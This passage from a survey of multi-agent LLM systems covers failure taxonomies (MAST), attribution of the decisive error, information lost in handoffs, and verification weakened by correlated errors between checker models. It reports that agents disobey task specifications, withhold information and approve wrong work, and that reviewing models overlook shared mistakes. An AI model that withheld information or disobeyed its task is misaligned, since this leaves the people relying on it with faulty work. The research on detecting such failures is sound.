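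The choice of model also made a large difference. Across the two frameworks, runs with CodeLlama 7B averaged 6.9 failure modes each, against 2.5 for Qwen2.5-Coder. These figures suggest that better models remove many of the failures, though Cemri and colleagues expect that better models alone will not remove them all.

### What the labels can show

MAST labels record symptoms more reliably than causes. If an agent fails to use a fact, another agent may have withheld it, the agent may have ignored it, or the software may have cut it from the conversation history. Cemri and colleagues point out this difficulty. Some pairs of failure modes are also correlated, with coefficients of up to 0.63.

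Many labeled failures also don't cause the run to fail. Cemri and colleagues compared successful and failed runs of ChatDev and MetaGPT (60 in total, judging by their percentages). Successful runs averaged about 1.0 failure modes and failed runs about 1.3. Incorrect verification occurred in 18% of successful runs and 26% of failed ones.

Cemri and colleagues consider withholding information and failing to recognize when to stop especially harmful because these two modes appeared almost exclusively in failed runs. But only two of the 60 runs had the first problem, and four had the second. Four labels assigned to runs at random would all land on failed runs about 15% of the time.

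The name of the misalignment category can also mislead. Reasoning-action mismatch makes up two fifths of the category, yet an agent working alone can plan one thing and do another. Only three of the 14 modes clearly require a second agent (violating a role, withholding information and ignoring another agent's input), and together they account for about 4% of the labels.

*How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) adapts MAST to single agents that operate a computer. It keeps two failure modes unchanged, disobeying the task and premature termination, and includes modified versions of step repetition, lost history, failure to recognize when to stop, and reasoning-action mismatch. It replaces failures of communication between agents with failures to carry information from one step to the next.

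Cemri and colleagues did not label control runs in which a single agent did the same tasks with the same model, so their data don't measure how much teamwork adds to these problems. For example, step repetition is the most common failure mode in their data, but a single agent might repeat itself just as often.

The choice of models is another limitation. GPT-4o produced 721 of the 1,642 traces, Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced 323, and the rest came from GPT-4, GPT-4o-mini and the two small coding models. How often each failure mode occurs varies so much between models and frameworks that the overall shares probably don't describe current teams.

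One later study, *Ask Your Advisor* (2026), found a very different pattern when it applied MAST to more than 1,600 failed runs of agents that could consult a stronger model. Incorrect verification and ignored input were the dominant problems, although ignored input had made up only 1.9% of the original MAST labels. The setting probably explains part of the change, because an agent that receives advice has more opportunities to ignore it. The study describes its labels as a breakdown of the remaining failures, not as their causes.

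Other researchers have looked for failures that MAST leaves out. *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (2026) sorts failures from research papers and GitHub into 65 types. About 63% of the GitHub cases belong to types with no counterpart in MAST. That figure is approximate, because a case-by-case check of 50 GitHub failures agreed with the mapping between the two taxonomies on only 36. All 14 MAST modes have a counterpart among the 65 types, though MAST makes finer distinctions about coordination.

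*Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) covers agents that work for different people and keep private information. It reports that step repetition, lost history and conversation resets do not occur when each agent holds its own context. These three modes account for about a fifth of the original labels. The result may not hold for all teams with separate contexts, because even a single agent can get stuck repeating a step.

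### The decisive error

A list of failure modes doesn't show which mistake made a particular run fail. Failure attribution is the attempt to find the responsible agent and step. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, define the target in terms of what would have happened if an agent had acted correctly. Let τ be a run, and let Z(τ) be 1 if it fails and 0 if it succeeds. If agent i makes a mistake at step t, τ<sup>(i,t)</sup> is the same run with that mistake corrected. Then

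Δ<sub>i,t</sub> = 1 if Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ<sup>(i,t)</sup>) = 0, and Δ<sub>i,t</sub> = 0 otherwise

The decisive error is the earliest mistake for which Δ is 1, meaning that correcting it would have made the run succeed.

Suppose a team has to report how much a town grew between 2010 and 2020. At step 3, a web agent copies the 2010 population from the wrong row of a table. At step 6, another agent calculates the growth correctly from this wrong number. At step 8, a checking agent approves the result. The decisive error is at step 3, although the wrong percentage first appears at step 6.

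The definition makes the strong assumption that everything before the corrected step stays the same and the later steps change as needed to be correct. Real agents might have made a different mistake at step 5 even with the right population figure. The decisive error is therefore the step where a correction could have saved the run, though it might not have.

*Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) instead defines the decisive error as the earliest point at which failure becomes inevitable. If a checking agent is responsible for catching a mistake, the run can still succeed until that agent misses it. By this definition, the decisive error in the example is at step 8, and the checker is responsible. A developer would improve the web search under the first definition and the checking under the second.

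### How accurately models find the cause

Zhang and colleagues created Who&When, the first dataset for this task. It contains 184 failures from 127 agent teams, all attempting questions that require research and tools. An algorithm designed 126 of the teams, each for one question. The other, Magentic-One, is a hand-crafted team with an orchestrator. It produced 58 of the failures, and its logs are much longer.

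Three experts labeled the responsible agent and the decisive step in each log. GPT-4o then did the same task in three ways: reading the whole log at once, reading one step at a time until it detected a mistake, and repeatedly choosing the half of the log it judged to contain the mistake. Averaged over all conditions, reading the whole log was the best method for identifying the agent, with 53.5% accuracy, and going step by step was the best for identifying the step, with 14.2%.

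Accuracy has since improved, as the table shows. The 2025 rows are for tests in which the model did not have the correct answer to the team's question.

| Method | Algorithm-designed teams: agent | Algorithm-designed teams: step | Magentic-One: agent | Magentic-One: step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 29.1% | 19.1% | 12.0% | 4.2% |
| GPT-4o, whole log (2025) | 51.1% | 13.5% | 53.4% | 3.5% |
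| GPT-4o, step by step (2025) | 26.0% | 15.3% | 32.8% | 8.8% |
| EMFA with GPT-4o (2026) | 66.7% | 50.0% | 74.1% | 32.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, direct prompt (2026) | 65.1% | 52.4% | 67.9% | 35.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, direct prompt (2026) | 61.9% | 46.0% | 78.6% | 39.3% |
| Claude Opus 5, direct prompt (2026) | 66.7% | 50.8% | 82.1% | 35.7% |

*Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) presents EMFA, a method for finding the step that caused a run to fail. EMFA starts from the step where the failure becomes visible and traces which earlier steps supplied the information used there. It also looks for loops in which agents repeat themselves without progress. This yields up to four candidates, and a language model then judges which one, if repaired, would have saved the run. Without the tracing, accuracy at identifying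 the faulty step in Magentic-One's runs fell from 32.8% to 1.7%.

*A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports the results for the newer models. With a direct prompt, these models are about as accurate as GPT-4o with the more elaborate method. However, the percentages correspond to only 63 logs of algorithm-designed teams and 28 of Magentic-One. One Magentic-One log changes the result by 3.6 percentage points, so the ranking of the newer models is unreliable.

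The best of these methods still identifies the wrong step in about half of the short logs and more than 60% of the long ones. A near miss can still be useful, and on Magentic-One, GPT-4o reading the whole log came within five steps of the decisive error in 43% of cases. Errors can also partly cancel out over many logs. All three of Zhang and colleagues' methods correctly identified the agent most often responsible for Magentic-One's failures.

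### Why the cause is hard to locate

An early mistake may have no visible effect until many steps later, when other agents have already built on it. Qi, Ma and colleagues (2026) describe in *Beyond Individual Intelligence* how such cascades hide the original error. Chen and colleagues measured the effect on TraceElephant, their set of 220 failures. For Magentic-One, their method located 52% of the decisive errors that occurred in the last third of a run, but only 8% of those in the first third. The accuracy of all of Zhang and colleagues' methods fell to nearly zero on the longest logs, which had 93 to 130 steps.

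Logs also often leave out what each agent saw. Who&When contains the agents' outputs but not their full inputs, so a reader can't always tell whether an agent ignored a fact or never received it. Chen and colleagues estimate that this makes reliable attribution impossible for at least 21% of the failures in Who&When. TraceElephant includes the inputs and a description of each system. With this information, an agent that searched the logs identified the responsible agent in 65.9% of cases and the responsible step in 30.3%, compared with about 54% and 17% without it. Re-running the system from suspected steps raised step accuracy to 33.3%. In all these tests, the agent searching the logs also knew the correct answer to the original task.

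Human experts also find it difficult to attribute failures. Zhang and colleagues' three annotators spent 84 hours on 184 failures, about 27 minutes per failure, and were uncertain about 15% to 30% of their labels. They judged what a correction would have achieved but did not run the corrected version. Some failures may not have a single right answer. *DeFA* (2026) notes that the official scoring of Who&When Pro, a larger successor dataset, accepts several answers for some runs.

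Who&When Pro avoids much of the guesswork about which step caused a failure by creating failures on purpose. According to *ReCast* (2026), its builders inserted one error into each of many successful runs and kept the 12,326 runs that then failed. However, an inserted error can be recognizable for the wrong reasons.

Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, showed this with a simple word-based classifier that read each step's reasoning without the steps before or after it. The classifier found 95% to 100% of the errors in two of the dataset's agent systems. On the same runs of one of these systems, a text-game agent, GPT-4.1 found only 58.8%. In nearly every run of this system, the agent's recorded reasoning stopped right after the inserted error, so a program could find the error just by checking where the reasoning stopped.

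Small models trained on these runs learned to rely on this accidental clue. They scored at least 99.7%, but lost 31 to 99 points when Xu and Gao added plausible reasoning after the error. Untrained models lost at most 9 points. On AFTraj, a dataset that mixes inserted and natural failures, a word-based classifier and GPT-4.1 each scored 50.3%. The classifier did better on inserted errors (65.7% against 48.1%), while GPT-4.1 did better on natural ones (54.5% against 20.0%). A high score on inserted errors is therefore weak evidence that a method can diagnose real failures.

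The same concern applies to Zheng and colleagues' suggestion that models often detect the decisive error without reporting it. They trained a simple classifier on the internal activations of small open models. For Qwen2.5 7B, the classifier identified the decisive step in 47.6% of the logs from algorithm-designed teams, while the model's own answers were right at most 14.3% of the time. But they trained it on labeled failures from the same dataset, so it may have picked up regularities in the labels as well as information already in the model's activations.

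Data on which agent and step caused each failure give a rough idea of how many failures begin with coordination. In TraceElephant, about half or more of the decisive errors came from agents that did the practical work, such as browsing the web or editing code. Orchestrators and planners were responsible for 18% to 29%, often because they divided the task badly or chose the wrong agent. Many failures seem to start with mistakes that a single agent could also make. But a web agent blamed for an error may have received a poor instruction, and a label that names one agent and one step can't show how both the instruction and the web agent contributed.

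## Information lost at handoffs

In a handoff, one agent passes work or information to another, usually in a short message rather than with the sender's full context. The receiver then has to rediscover or guess whatever the sender left out. An agent can write a poor instruction even when it knows everything the receiver needs.

### One handoff, step by step

Suppose an agent has spent an hour adding gift cards to a web shop, and a second agent will build the refund page. The first agent has learned three things that affect refunds. Its code stores balances in whole cents because decimals caused rounding errors. The payment service rejects refunds after 90 days. The shop's owner mentioned at the start that customers can't exchange gift cards for cash, so refunds for gift card orders have to go back to the gift card.

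The sender writes: "Gift cards work and all tests pass. Balances are in the gift_cards table. Please build the refund page." The message is accurate, but the sender left out the owner's rule because nothing it had built so far depended on that rule.

The receiver opens the table and finds a balance of 2500. The code divides balances by 100 before displaying them, so the receiver correctly infers that the shop stores balances in cents. It learns about the 90-day limit when a test refund fails. But the owner's rule about gift card refunds isn't in the code or the tests, so the receiver sends refunds to bank cards, as the rest of the shop does. A customer can now turn a gift card into cash by buying something and returning it.

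The receiver had no indication that the rule existed, so it had no reason to request it. In MAST's AppWorld example, the supervisor likewise never requested the username format, which another agent had.

The sender could pass on its full history instead. If the hour of work produced 200,000 tokens, reading them would cost $1.60 at Claude Fable 5.2's price and fill a fifth of a one-million-token context window.

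### The data processing inequality

Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, analyze this loss with a theorem from information theory, the data processing inequality. Let Y be the correct answer, C the full context, and M = g(C) a message that an agent writes from that context. Then

I(Y; M) ≤ I(Y; C)

Here I(Y; C) is the mutual information between Y and C, which measures in bits how much C reduces the uncertainty about Y. Suppose a fault is equally likely to be in any of four services, so the uncertainty is two bits. The sender can identify the service from its logs, so I(Y; C) is two bits. If the sender reports only that the fault is in one of the two payment services, I(Y; M) is one bit, and the receiver has to guess between them.

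An agent that has C could write the same message M to itself and then decide exactly as the receiver would. It can therefore match any accuracy the receiver can reach from M, and it may do better by using the rest of C.

Tran and Kiela conclude that a single agent should do at least as well as a team if both have the same reasoning budget and the single agent uses its context perfectly. Their argument also assumes that the message passed between agents comes only from that context, so it doesn't cover a receiver that runs a new test or has documents of its own.

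The inequality compares the best possible decisions from C and from M, and real models fall short of both. A model may reason better from a clear summary than from the full record, just as a sorted list of names is easier to search than a shuffled one even though it contains no more information. The inequality also has no term for the amount of reasoning, so it can't predict which of two real systems will perform better on equal budgets.

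Long contexts are the most important exception. Tran and Kiela write C̃ for the part of the full context C that the agent uses. The message still can't contain more information than C, but it can contain more than C̃. For example, an agent that reads 800,000 tokens of logs may overlook the one line that matters. If five agents each read a fifth of the logs, one of them may notice the line and report it.

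### A test with equal reasoning budgets

Tran and Kiela tested their prediction on questions that require several facts, such as the birthplace of the director of a certain film. The questions came from two benchmarks, FRAMES and MuSiQue, and the agents had no tools. The models were Qwen3-30B-A3B, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each system had a maximum number of thinking tokens, which a team had to share among its members. Tran and Kiela compared a single agent with five kinds of team:

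- **Sequential:** a planner divides the question into steps, and agents work through them in order, passing their results forward.
- **Parallel subtasks:** a planner divides the question into parts that agents answer at the same time.
- **Parallel roles:** two agents try to answer the question, a third extracts facts and a fourth looks for pitfalls.
- **Debate:** two agents answer, then criticize each other's answers.
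- **Ensemble:** several agents answer independently, and a judge picks one answer.

In all but the ensemble, a final agent combines the outputs. The table gives average accuracy over the four models and two benchmarks.

| Thinking tokens | Single agent | Sequential | Parallel subtasks | Parallel roles | Debate | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0% | 36.4% | 32.2% | 36.3% | 37.0% | 28.0% |
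| 500 | 39.0% | 37.6% | 34.2% | 36.5% | 38.0% | 31.0% |
| 1,000 | 41.8% | 37.9% | 36.9% | 38.1% | 38.8% | 33.3% |
| 2,000 | 42.1% | 38.9% | 38.3% | 39.8% | 40.3% | 37.2% |
| 5,000 | 42.7% | 38.6% | 39.6% | 41.7% | 42.0% | 41.1% |
| 10,000 | 42.6% | 38.7% | 39.9% | 42.3% | 42.0% | 42.0% |

The single agent had the highest average at every budget from 500 tokens up, but at 10,000 tokens three of the five teams were within a point of it. Most teams beat the single agent at 100 tokens, but Tran and Kiela discount this result because neither side could produce useful reasoning with so few tokens. Debate also beat the single agent in some individual cases. With Gemini 2.5 Pro and 5,000 tokens on MuSiQue, debate scored 47.0% and the single agent 41.9%. A single agent told to first consider several interpretations scored 45.5%.

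This experiment is one of the nine studies in the PACE audit, where Sajjadi Mohammadabadi objects that the sequential team is really one agent thinking in stages. Leaving the experiment out changes the average difference from 0.7 points against the teams to 0.2 points in their favor. But that small advantage depends on the 100-token budget; over the other five, debate trailed the single agent by an average of 1.4 points.

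The token budgets were upper limits, and the single agent often used less. With Gemini 2.5 Flash and a limit of 1,000 tokens on MuSiQue, the sequential team's visible reasoning was about twice as long as the single agent's. But the team answered only 337 of 1,175 questions correctly, while the single agent answered 389.

Tran and Kiela's records of these runs also suggest what the team lost. Sometimes the correct answer appeared in a system's reasoning but not in its final answer. By their percentages, this happened on about 42 questions for the team and about 33 for the single agent, a difference that is a small part of the 52-question gap. More often, the team never wrote down the correct answer. It considered about twice as many people, places and other entities as the single agent, and Tran and Kiela observe that it drifted from the conditions in the question. The broader search sometimes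 helped, and the team was right on 72 questions that the single agent got wrong.

Tran and Kiela tested the exception for poorly used contexts by damaging the text before giving it to Qwen3. The single agent was ahead of the sequential team when they replaced 30% of the tokens with random ones, but the team was clearly better when they replaced 70%. Masking tokens gave a similar pattern. But the single agent stayed ahead when they added irrelevant sentences, and it was slightly ahead when they deleted 70% of the tokens.

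These results support the exception only indirectly. The team and the single agent both received the damaged text, so the team's messages could not contain more information about the answer than the single agent had. The team must have made better use of what remained. Random damage is also a poor imitation of a very long context, in which every word is intact but the model fails to use some of them.

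### When messages can add information

Communication can help when agents start with different evidence. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi states the condition precisely. Let X<sub>shared</sub> be what every agent receives, X<sub>1</sub> to X<sub>K</sub> the evidence that each of K agents receives privately, and H the full record of their messages. Proposition 3.1 of *PACE* is

if I(Y; X<sub>1</sub>, …, X<sub>K</sub> | X<sub>shared</sub>) = 0, then I(Y; H | X<sub>shared</sub>) = 0

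If the agents' private evidence adds nothing to the shared evidence, their messages can't add anything either. The agents write their messages using only these two kinds of evidence, so the proof can apply the data processing inequality to the whole team. As in Tran and Kiela's argument, an outside source such as a test result can still add information.

The private evidence has to be considered together, because pieces that are useless alone can settle the answer in combination. Suppose three agents each hold one random bit, and the answer is the exclusive-or of the bits, which is 1 if an odd number of them are 1 and 0 otherwise. Ana's bit is 1, Ben's is 0 and Cleo's is 1, so the answer is 0. Ana's bit alone leaves the answer at even odds. If Ben sends Ana his bit, she knows that the answer is 0 if Cleo's bit is 1, and 1 if it is 0, so the odds are still even. Once Cleo sends hers too, Ana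 is certain:

I(Y; X<sub>1</sub>) = 0,  I(Y; X<sub>1</sub>, X<sub>2</sub>) = 0,  I(Y; X<sub>1</sub>, X<sub>2</sub>, X<sub>3</sub>) = 1 bit

A single agent with all three bits would need no messages, but agents who voted without exchanging messages would do no better than a coin toss. Summaries can also omit needed information. Ben's bit is irrelevant by itself, so he will leave it out if he reports only what seems to him to bear on the answer.

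Such a gain requires different evidence, but the agents also have to mention what they know and use what the others tell them. In Li and colleagues' hidden-profile tasks, such as the evacuation, teams did far worse than single agents that had every fact.

In Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's hidden-profile experiment, five Llama 3.1 8B agents each held two private clues, while the clues given to all of them favored the wrong candidate. In the first round, 78.7% of the agents' answers named that candidate. All five agents mentioned both of their private clues in only 6.0% of items. When an agent and its four peers had all named the wrong candidate, the agent changed its answer only 4.4% of the time.

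In a control condition, the agents received messages from unrelated items instead of their peers' real messages. They abandoned the wrong candidate 63.0% of the time in the same situation, and their final accuracy was 24.8%, which is no better than random guessing but higher than the 18.2% in the real debate. The comparison is imperfect because the unrelated messages used more tokens and the same four candidate names appeared in every item. Still, the peers' repeated wrong answer seems to have outweighed the clues they passed on.

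A reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1 14B, did even worse. It solved all 50 items when working alone with all the evidence, but none as a team with divided evidence. It put 94% of its text into private reasoning instead of messages to its peers. Both models are small, though Paliskara and colleagues' clinic experiment also found a large loss from scattered facts with GPT-5.6-sol.

### Cognition and Anthropic

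In June 2025, two companies that build agents published apparently opposite advice about this problem. Walden Yan, a co-founder of Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, argued in *Don't Build Multi-Agents* that parallel agents are unreliable because they don't share enough context. His two principles, as quoted in *Context Engineering* (2025), are that agents should share their full records, "not just individual messages", and that "actions carry implicit decisions", which can conflict.

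*Cognition / Devin*, a summary of the post, includes Yan's example of two agents building a copy of the game Flappy Bird. One misreads its instructions and makes a background that looks like Super Mario, while the other makes a bird that moves nothing like the original. Giving both agents the full request could correct the misreading, but the bird and background might still clash in style because each agent chooses a style without seeing the other's work. Yan therefore recommended a single agent that works through the whole task in order.

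Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* describes a team of Claude agents that outperformed a single agent in internal tests. One task was to name all the board members of the information technology companies in the S&P 500. The team divided the companies among subagents and found the answers, while the single agent searched one step at a time and failed.

The team also used more tokens. Anthropic found that a team typically uses 15 times as many tokens as a chat and a single agent about 4 times as many, so a team uses nearly four times as many as a single agent. On BrowseComp, which tests finding obscure facts online, token use alone explained 80% of the variation in performance. Anthropic concluded that teams work "mainly because they help spend enough tokens". A single agent might have had trouble using as many, because its context window held only 200,000 tokens.

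ZenML's *Building production multi agent research systems with Claude* describes an early version of Anthropic's system in which the orchestrator handed subagents instructions as short as "research the semiconductor shortage". One subagent researched the 2021 car chip crisis, while two others duplicated each other's work on current supply chains. Anthropic then had the orchestrator specify each subagent's goal, the format of its report, the tools and sources to use, and the limits of its assignment.

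The two companies disagreed less than their posts suggest. Two research agents that do the same search waste tokens but still produce compatible findings, whereas two coding agents that make different choices can produce parts that don't fit together. Anthropic itself wrote that teams were a poor fit for most coding tasks, which have many dependencies. LangChain, a company that makes software for building agents, concluded that both posts were largely about giving each agent the right context. The evidence on both sides was weak, since Yan used toy examples and Anthropic used an internal test without equal budgets.

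Anthropic has since become more cautious. *Building multi-agent systems* compares handoffs to the telephone game, as Yan has. Anthropic has seen developers spend months building elaborate teams of agents, then find that a better prompt for a single agent worked equally well.

Cognition has moved toward teams of agents. *Devin can now Manage Devins* (March 2026) introduced a coordinator that divides large tasks among copies of Devin, each on its own virtual machine, and resolves any conflicts. In April, Cognition wrote of multi-agent systems that "a narrower class works", in which several agents contribute ideas but only one changes the code at a time. The copies of Devin seem to be an exception, because they write code in parallel, though on separate parts of the task.

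ZenML's *Multi-Agent Systems in Production* (2026) summarizes Cognition's lessons about handoffs. When a small model asks a larger one for help, it does best to send its full context and ask a broad question such as "what should I do?", because a narrow question may miss the real problem. If the small model never opened an important file, the larger one should tell it to read the file and ask again. By default, larger models tended to guess at the contents instead.

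One of Cognition's successful designs deliberately withholds the coding agent's history from the agent that reviews its code changes. The reviewer finds an average of two bugs in each set of changes that Devin submits. Cognition attributes this partly to the reviewer's shorter context, which fits Tran and Kiela's exception for poorly used contexts. The coding agent then uses its knowledge of the user's wishes to decide which findings to act on. It is unclear how much withholding the history helps, because there is no comparison with a reviewer that sees all of it.

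Cognition had not solved the problem of sharing discoveries made during parallel work. If one copy of Devin learns something that should change what the others are doing, it has to recognize that the information matters to them and tell them before they build on the wrong assumption.

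## Verification and correlated errors

Verification means checking an output against the task's requirements before anyone uses it. It is the usual protection against wrong assumptions and other mistakes. Verification failures made up almost a quarter of MAST's labels. Even a careful check helps little if the checker tends to make the same mistakes as the agent it checks.

### How errors compound

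Suppose a task has s steps, each step succeeds with probability p whatever happened before, and a single failure ruins the result. The whole task then succeeds with probability p<sup>s</sup>.

| Steps | 99% reliable per step | 99.9% reliable per step |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90.4% | 99.0% |
| 100 | 36.6% | 90.5% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 36.8% |

On some tasks, models fail in a way that is consistent with an accumulation of small random errors. In the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) reports this pattern of failure on long sequences in a version of the puzzle, even when models are given an exact procedure.

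Agents that can see the results of their actions may recover from a first mistake, so it doesn't always ruin the task. Mistakes may also cluster. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) measures this with a "stickiness ratio", which compares the error rate after a wrong step with the error rate after a right one. When mistakes cluster, the formula underestimates the chance of success for a given error rate. If 1% of steps are wrong but mistakes come in runs of ten, a new run starts only about once in 1,000 steps, and about 90% of 100-step tasks contain no mistake.

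Checking each step greatly improves the success rate on long tasks. If a checker repairs half of the errors, per-step reliability rises from 99% to 99.5%, and the success rate over 100 steps rises from 37% to 61%. If it repairs nine errors in ten, the success rate is 90%.

### How often an accepted output is right

Let a be the worker's accuracy, t the share of right outputs that the checker accepts, and f the share of wrong outputs that it accepts. A share a × t of all outputs is right and accepted, and a share (1 − a) × f is wrong and accepted. By Bayes' rule, the probability that an accepted output is right is

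P(right | accepted) = a × t / (a × t + (1 − a) × f)

If a checker accepts correct and incorrect answers at the same rate, even 95%, the accepted answers are no more accurate on average than the answers it was given. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) calls the improvement in accuracy from checking the "verifier gain".

The table compares a hypothetical good checker with two real ones from *Checking the Checkers* (2026). The poor checker is a language model judging answers to MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems. The strict checker is AceMath-7B-RM, a model that scores mathematical answers. Its low rate of accepting wrong answers was measured on artificially corrupted answers, which may be easier to spot than natural mistakes.

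| Checker | Right work accepted | Wrong work accepted | Accepted work that is right, if the worker is 80% accurate | If 50% accurate | If 20% accurate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 95% | 5% | 98.7% | 95.0% | 82.6% |
| Strict | 60.8% | 2.0% | 99.2% | 96.8% | 88.4% |
| Poor | 83.8% | 33.6% | 90.9% | 71.4% | 38.4% |

The strict checker gives the most reliable results but rejects two fifths of correct outputs. When the worker is 80% accurate, the strict checker accepts only 49% of outputs, so the worker needs about two attempts per accepted output, compared with 1.3 for the good checker.

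These differences grow over several steps. Suppose a task has ten steps, and the worker repeats each step until the checker accepts it. A worker that gets each step right 80% of the time would complete 11% of such tasks correctly without a checker, 38% with the poor checker and 88% with the good one.

This calculation assumes that a new attempt has the same chance of success on every step. But an accuracy of 80% could also mean that the worker always succeeds on 80 of 100 steps and always fails on the other 20. On those 20 steps, the good checker rejects a wrong output 19 times out of 20, but the worker retries until one is accepted, so 20% of the final outputs are still wrong. Retrying helps only if a new attempt can avoid the old mistake. A limit on attempts at least shows which steps keep failing.

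### Why copies of one model check each other badly

A copy of the worker often has the same misconceptions. If an agent programs a subscription service and treats every month as 30 days, a copy that reviews the code may see nothing wrong. Suppose the good checker accepts 5% of careless slips but 90% of mistakes that come from a shared misconception, and the worker's mistakes are half of each kind. Then f rises from 5% to 47.5%, and with an 80% accurate worker, the share of accepted outputs that are right falls from 98.7% to 88.9%.

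A second opinion adds little for the same reason. In terms of odds, Bayes' rule is

odds after acceptance = a/(1 − a) × t/f

The poor checker's acceptance multiplies the odds that an output is right by about 2.5. If two such checkers make independent errors, the odds are multiplied by that factor twice, and an output both accept is right 96.1% of the time. If the second checker always repeats the first one's verdict, an output both accept is right 90.9% of the time, the same as with one checker.

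Lu and colleagues tested 37 open models from 2025 and earlier on nine benchmarks. Models gained least from checking their own answers and most from checks by a model of another family. Models that solved more problems were more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves and other models in their family, but slightly less likely to accept them from other families. Checkers also accepted more wrong answers when their own solutions resembled those of the model they were checking.

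The gain from self-checking may be small partly because Qwen3 models had already corrected some of their mistakes before the separate check began. They wrote phrases such as "let me check" in 96% of their solutions. However, these earlier corrections don't explain the bias that *Verification Mirage* (2026) reports. On questions about medical images, all six models tested accepted their own wrong answers more often than other models' wrong answers, even though they weren't told who had written them.

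A fresh context doesn't seem to solve the problem. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 samples of Claude Opus 4.6's work (code, tutorials and presentation scripts). The same model then reviewed them, either in the session that had produced them or in a new one. On a measure that combines errors found with false alarms avoided, the new session scored 28.6% and the original session 27.1%, not a significant difference. This casts some doubt on how much Cognition's reviewer gains from its clean context, though Song's two conditions also differed in whether the reviewer saw the original request.

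Two reviews in new sessions by the same model found 42.7% of the planted errors. Replacing one of them with a review by a different model raised this to 56.7%. But the mixed pair was not significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so some of the gain may come from GPT-5.4 being a better reviewer. Because Song planted the errors, the experiment measures whether models overlook the same things, not whether they accept their own mistakes.

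### The effective number of votes

Correlated errors are mistakes that several agents tend to make on the same items. Let q be the share of items each agent gets wrong. The correlation r between two agents' errors is

r = (share both get wrong − q²) / (q × (1 − q))

If two agents are each wrong on 20% of items and their errors are independent, both are wrong on 4% of items, and the correlation between their errors (r) is 0. If both are wrong on 12%, r is 0.5, and when one agent is wrong, the other is also wrong 60% of the time.

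Survey researchers have a formula for this situation, because interviewing ten members of one family tells them less than interviewing ten strangers. If v is the variance of one agent's errors, the average over n agents has the variance

v × (1 + (n − 1)r) / n

Averaging n<sub>eff</sub> independent agents gives the variance v/n<sub>eff</sub>. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of independent voters:

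n<sub>eff</sub> = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

With r = 0.5, ten agents are equivalent to 10/5.5, or about 1.8, independent agents. A hundred are equivalent to about 1.98, and adding more can never raise the figure above 1/r, which is 2.

The formula describes how much an average varies, and *The Phases of Hierarchy* (2026) points out that it does not directly limit what a majority vote can gain. For example, nine agents that answer yes-or-no questions with 80% accuracy and r = 0.5 are also worth 1.8 votes. If they all copy one answer on a random half of the questions and answer independently on the rest, their majority is right 89% of the time. If they instead always get two thirds of the questions right, and each is independently right only 40% of the time on the remaining third, accuracy and correlation are the same but the majority is right only 75.6% of the time. This is below the 80% accuracy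 of a single agent, because voting lowers accuracy on the questions that the agents usually get wrong.

### Measured correlations

Even answers that one model generates separately have correlated errors, because some questions are harder for that model than others. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity Combining for Multi-Path LLM Reasoning*, measured this on school mathematics problems with three model families. With 32 answers per question, the effective number of independent votes was 96% to 98% of its upper limit, which implies a limit of roughly two. Varying the prompt reduced the correlation in 55 of 60 combinations of model and benchmark, by an average of 16%.

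Different models also share many mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. Models from the same company agreed more, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models were wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time.

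Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The average error correlation was 0.39, which made the nine judges equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced less than one such item. Unanimous verdicts were right only 90.9% of the time.

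The reference answers in this test are the majority opinions of 100 people, who often disagreed, so some of the shared errors may be defensible readings of an ambiguous sentence. However, Kohli found that the amount of human disagreement explained only 6.8% of the panel's shortfall in accuracy.

Some other estimates overstate the dependence between models. *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026) treats five models' classifications as equivalent to 1.6 independent evaluations. It bases this figure on how often the models gave the same answer, including when they were right. By this measure, five perfect models would count as a single evaluation because they would always agree. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) avoids this mistake by calculating the correlation separately for items with right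 and wrong answers.

Models also share errors in forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average error correlation of 0.77 between GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions, which would make the three models equivalent to about 1.2 independent ones. Good forecasters also share errors, though, because some events surprise everyone.

### Do mixed-model teams do better?

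Yang, Qu and colleagues report the most striking result in favor of mixed teams in *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity* (2026). They used three small models, Qwen-2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, on seven reasoning and knowledge benchmarks.

| Team, deciding by vote | Agents | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| One model, same instructions | 16 | 65.3% |
| One model, different personas | 8 | 65.4% |
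| Different models, same instructions | 4 | 67.3% |
| Different models and personas | 2 | 67.7% |

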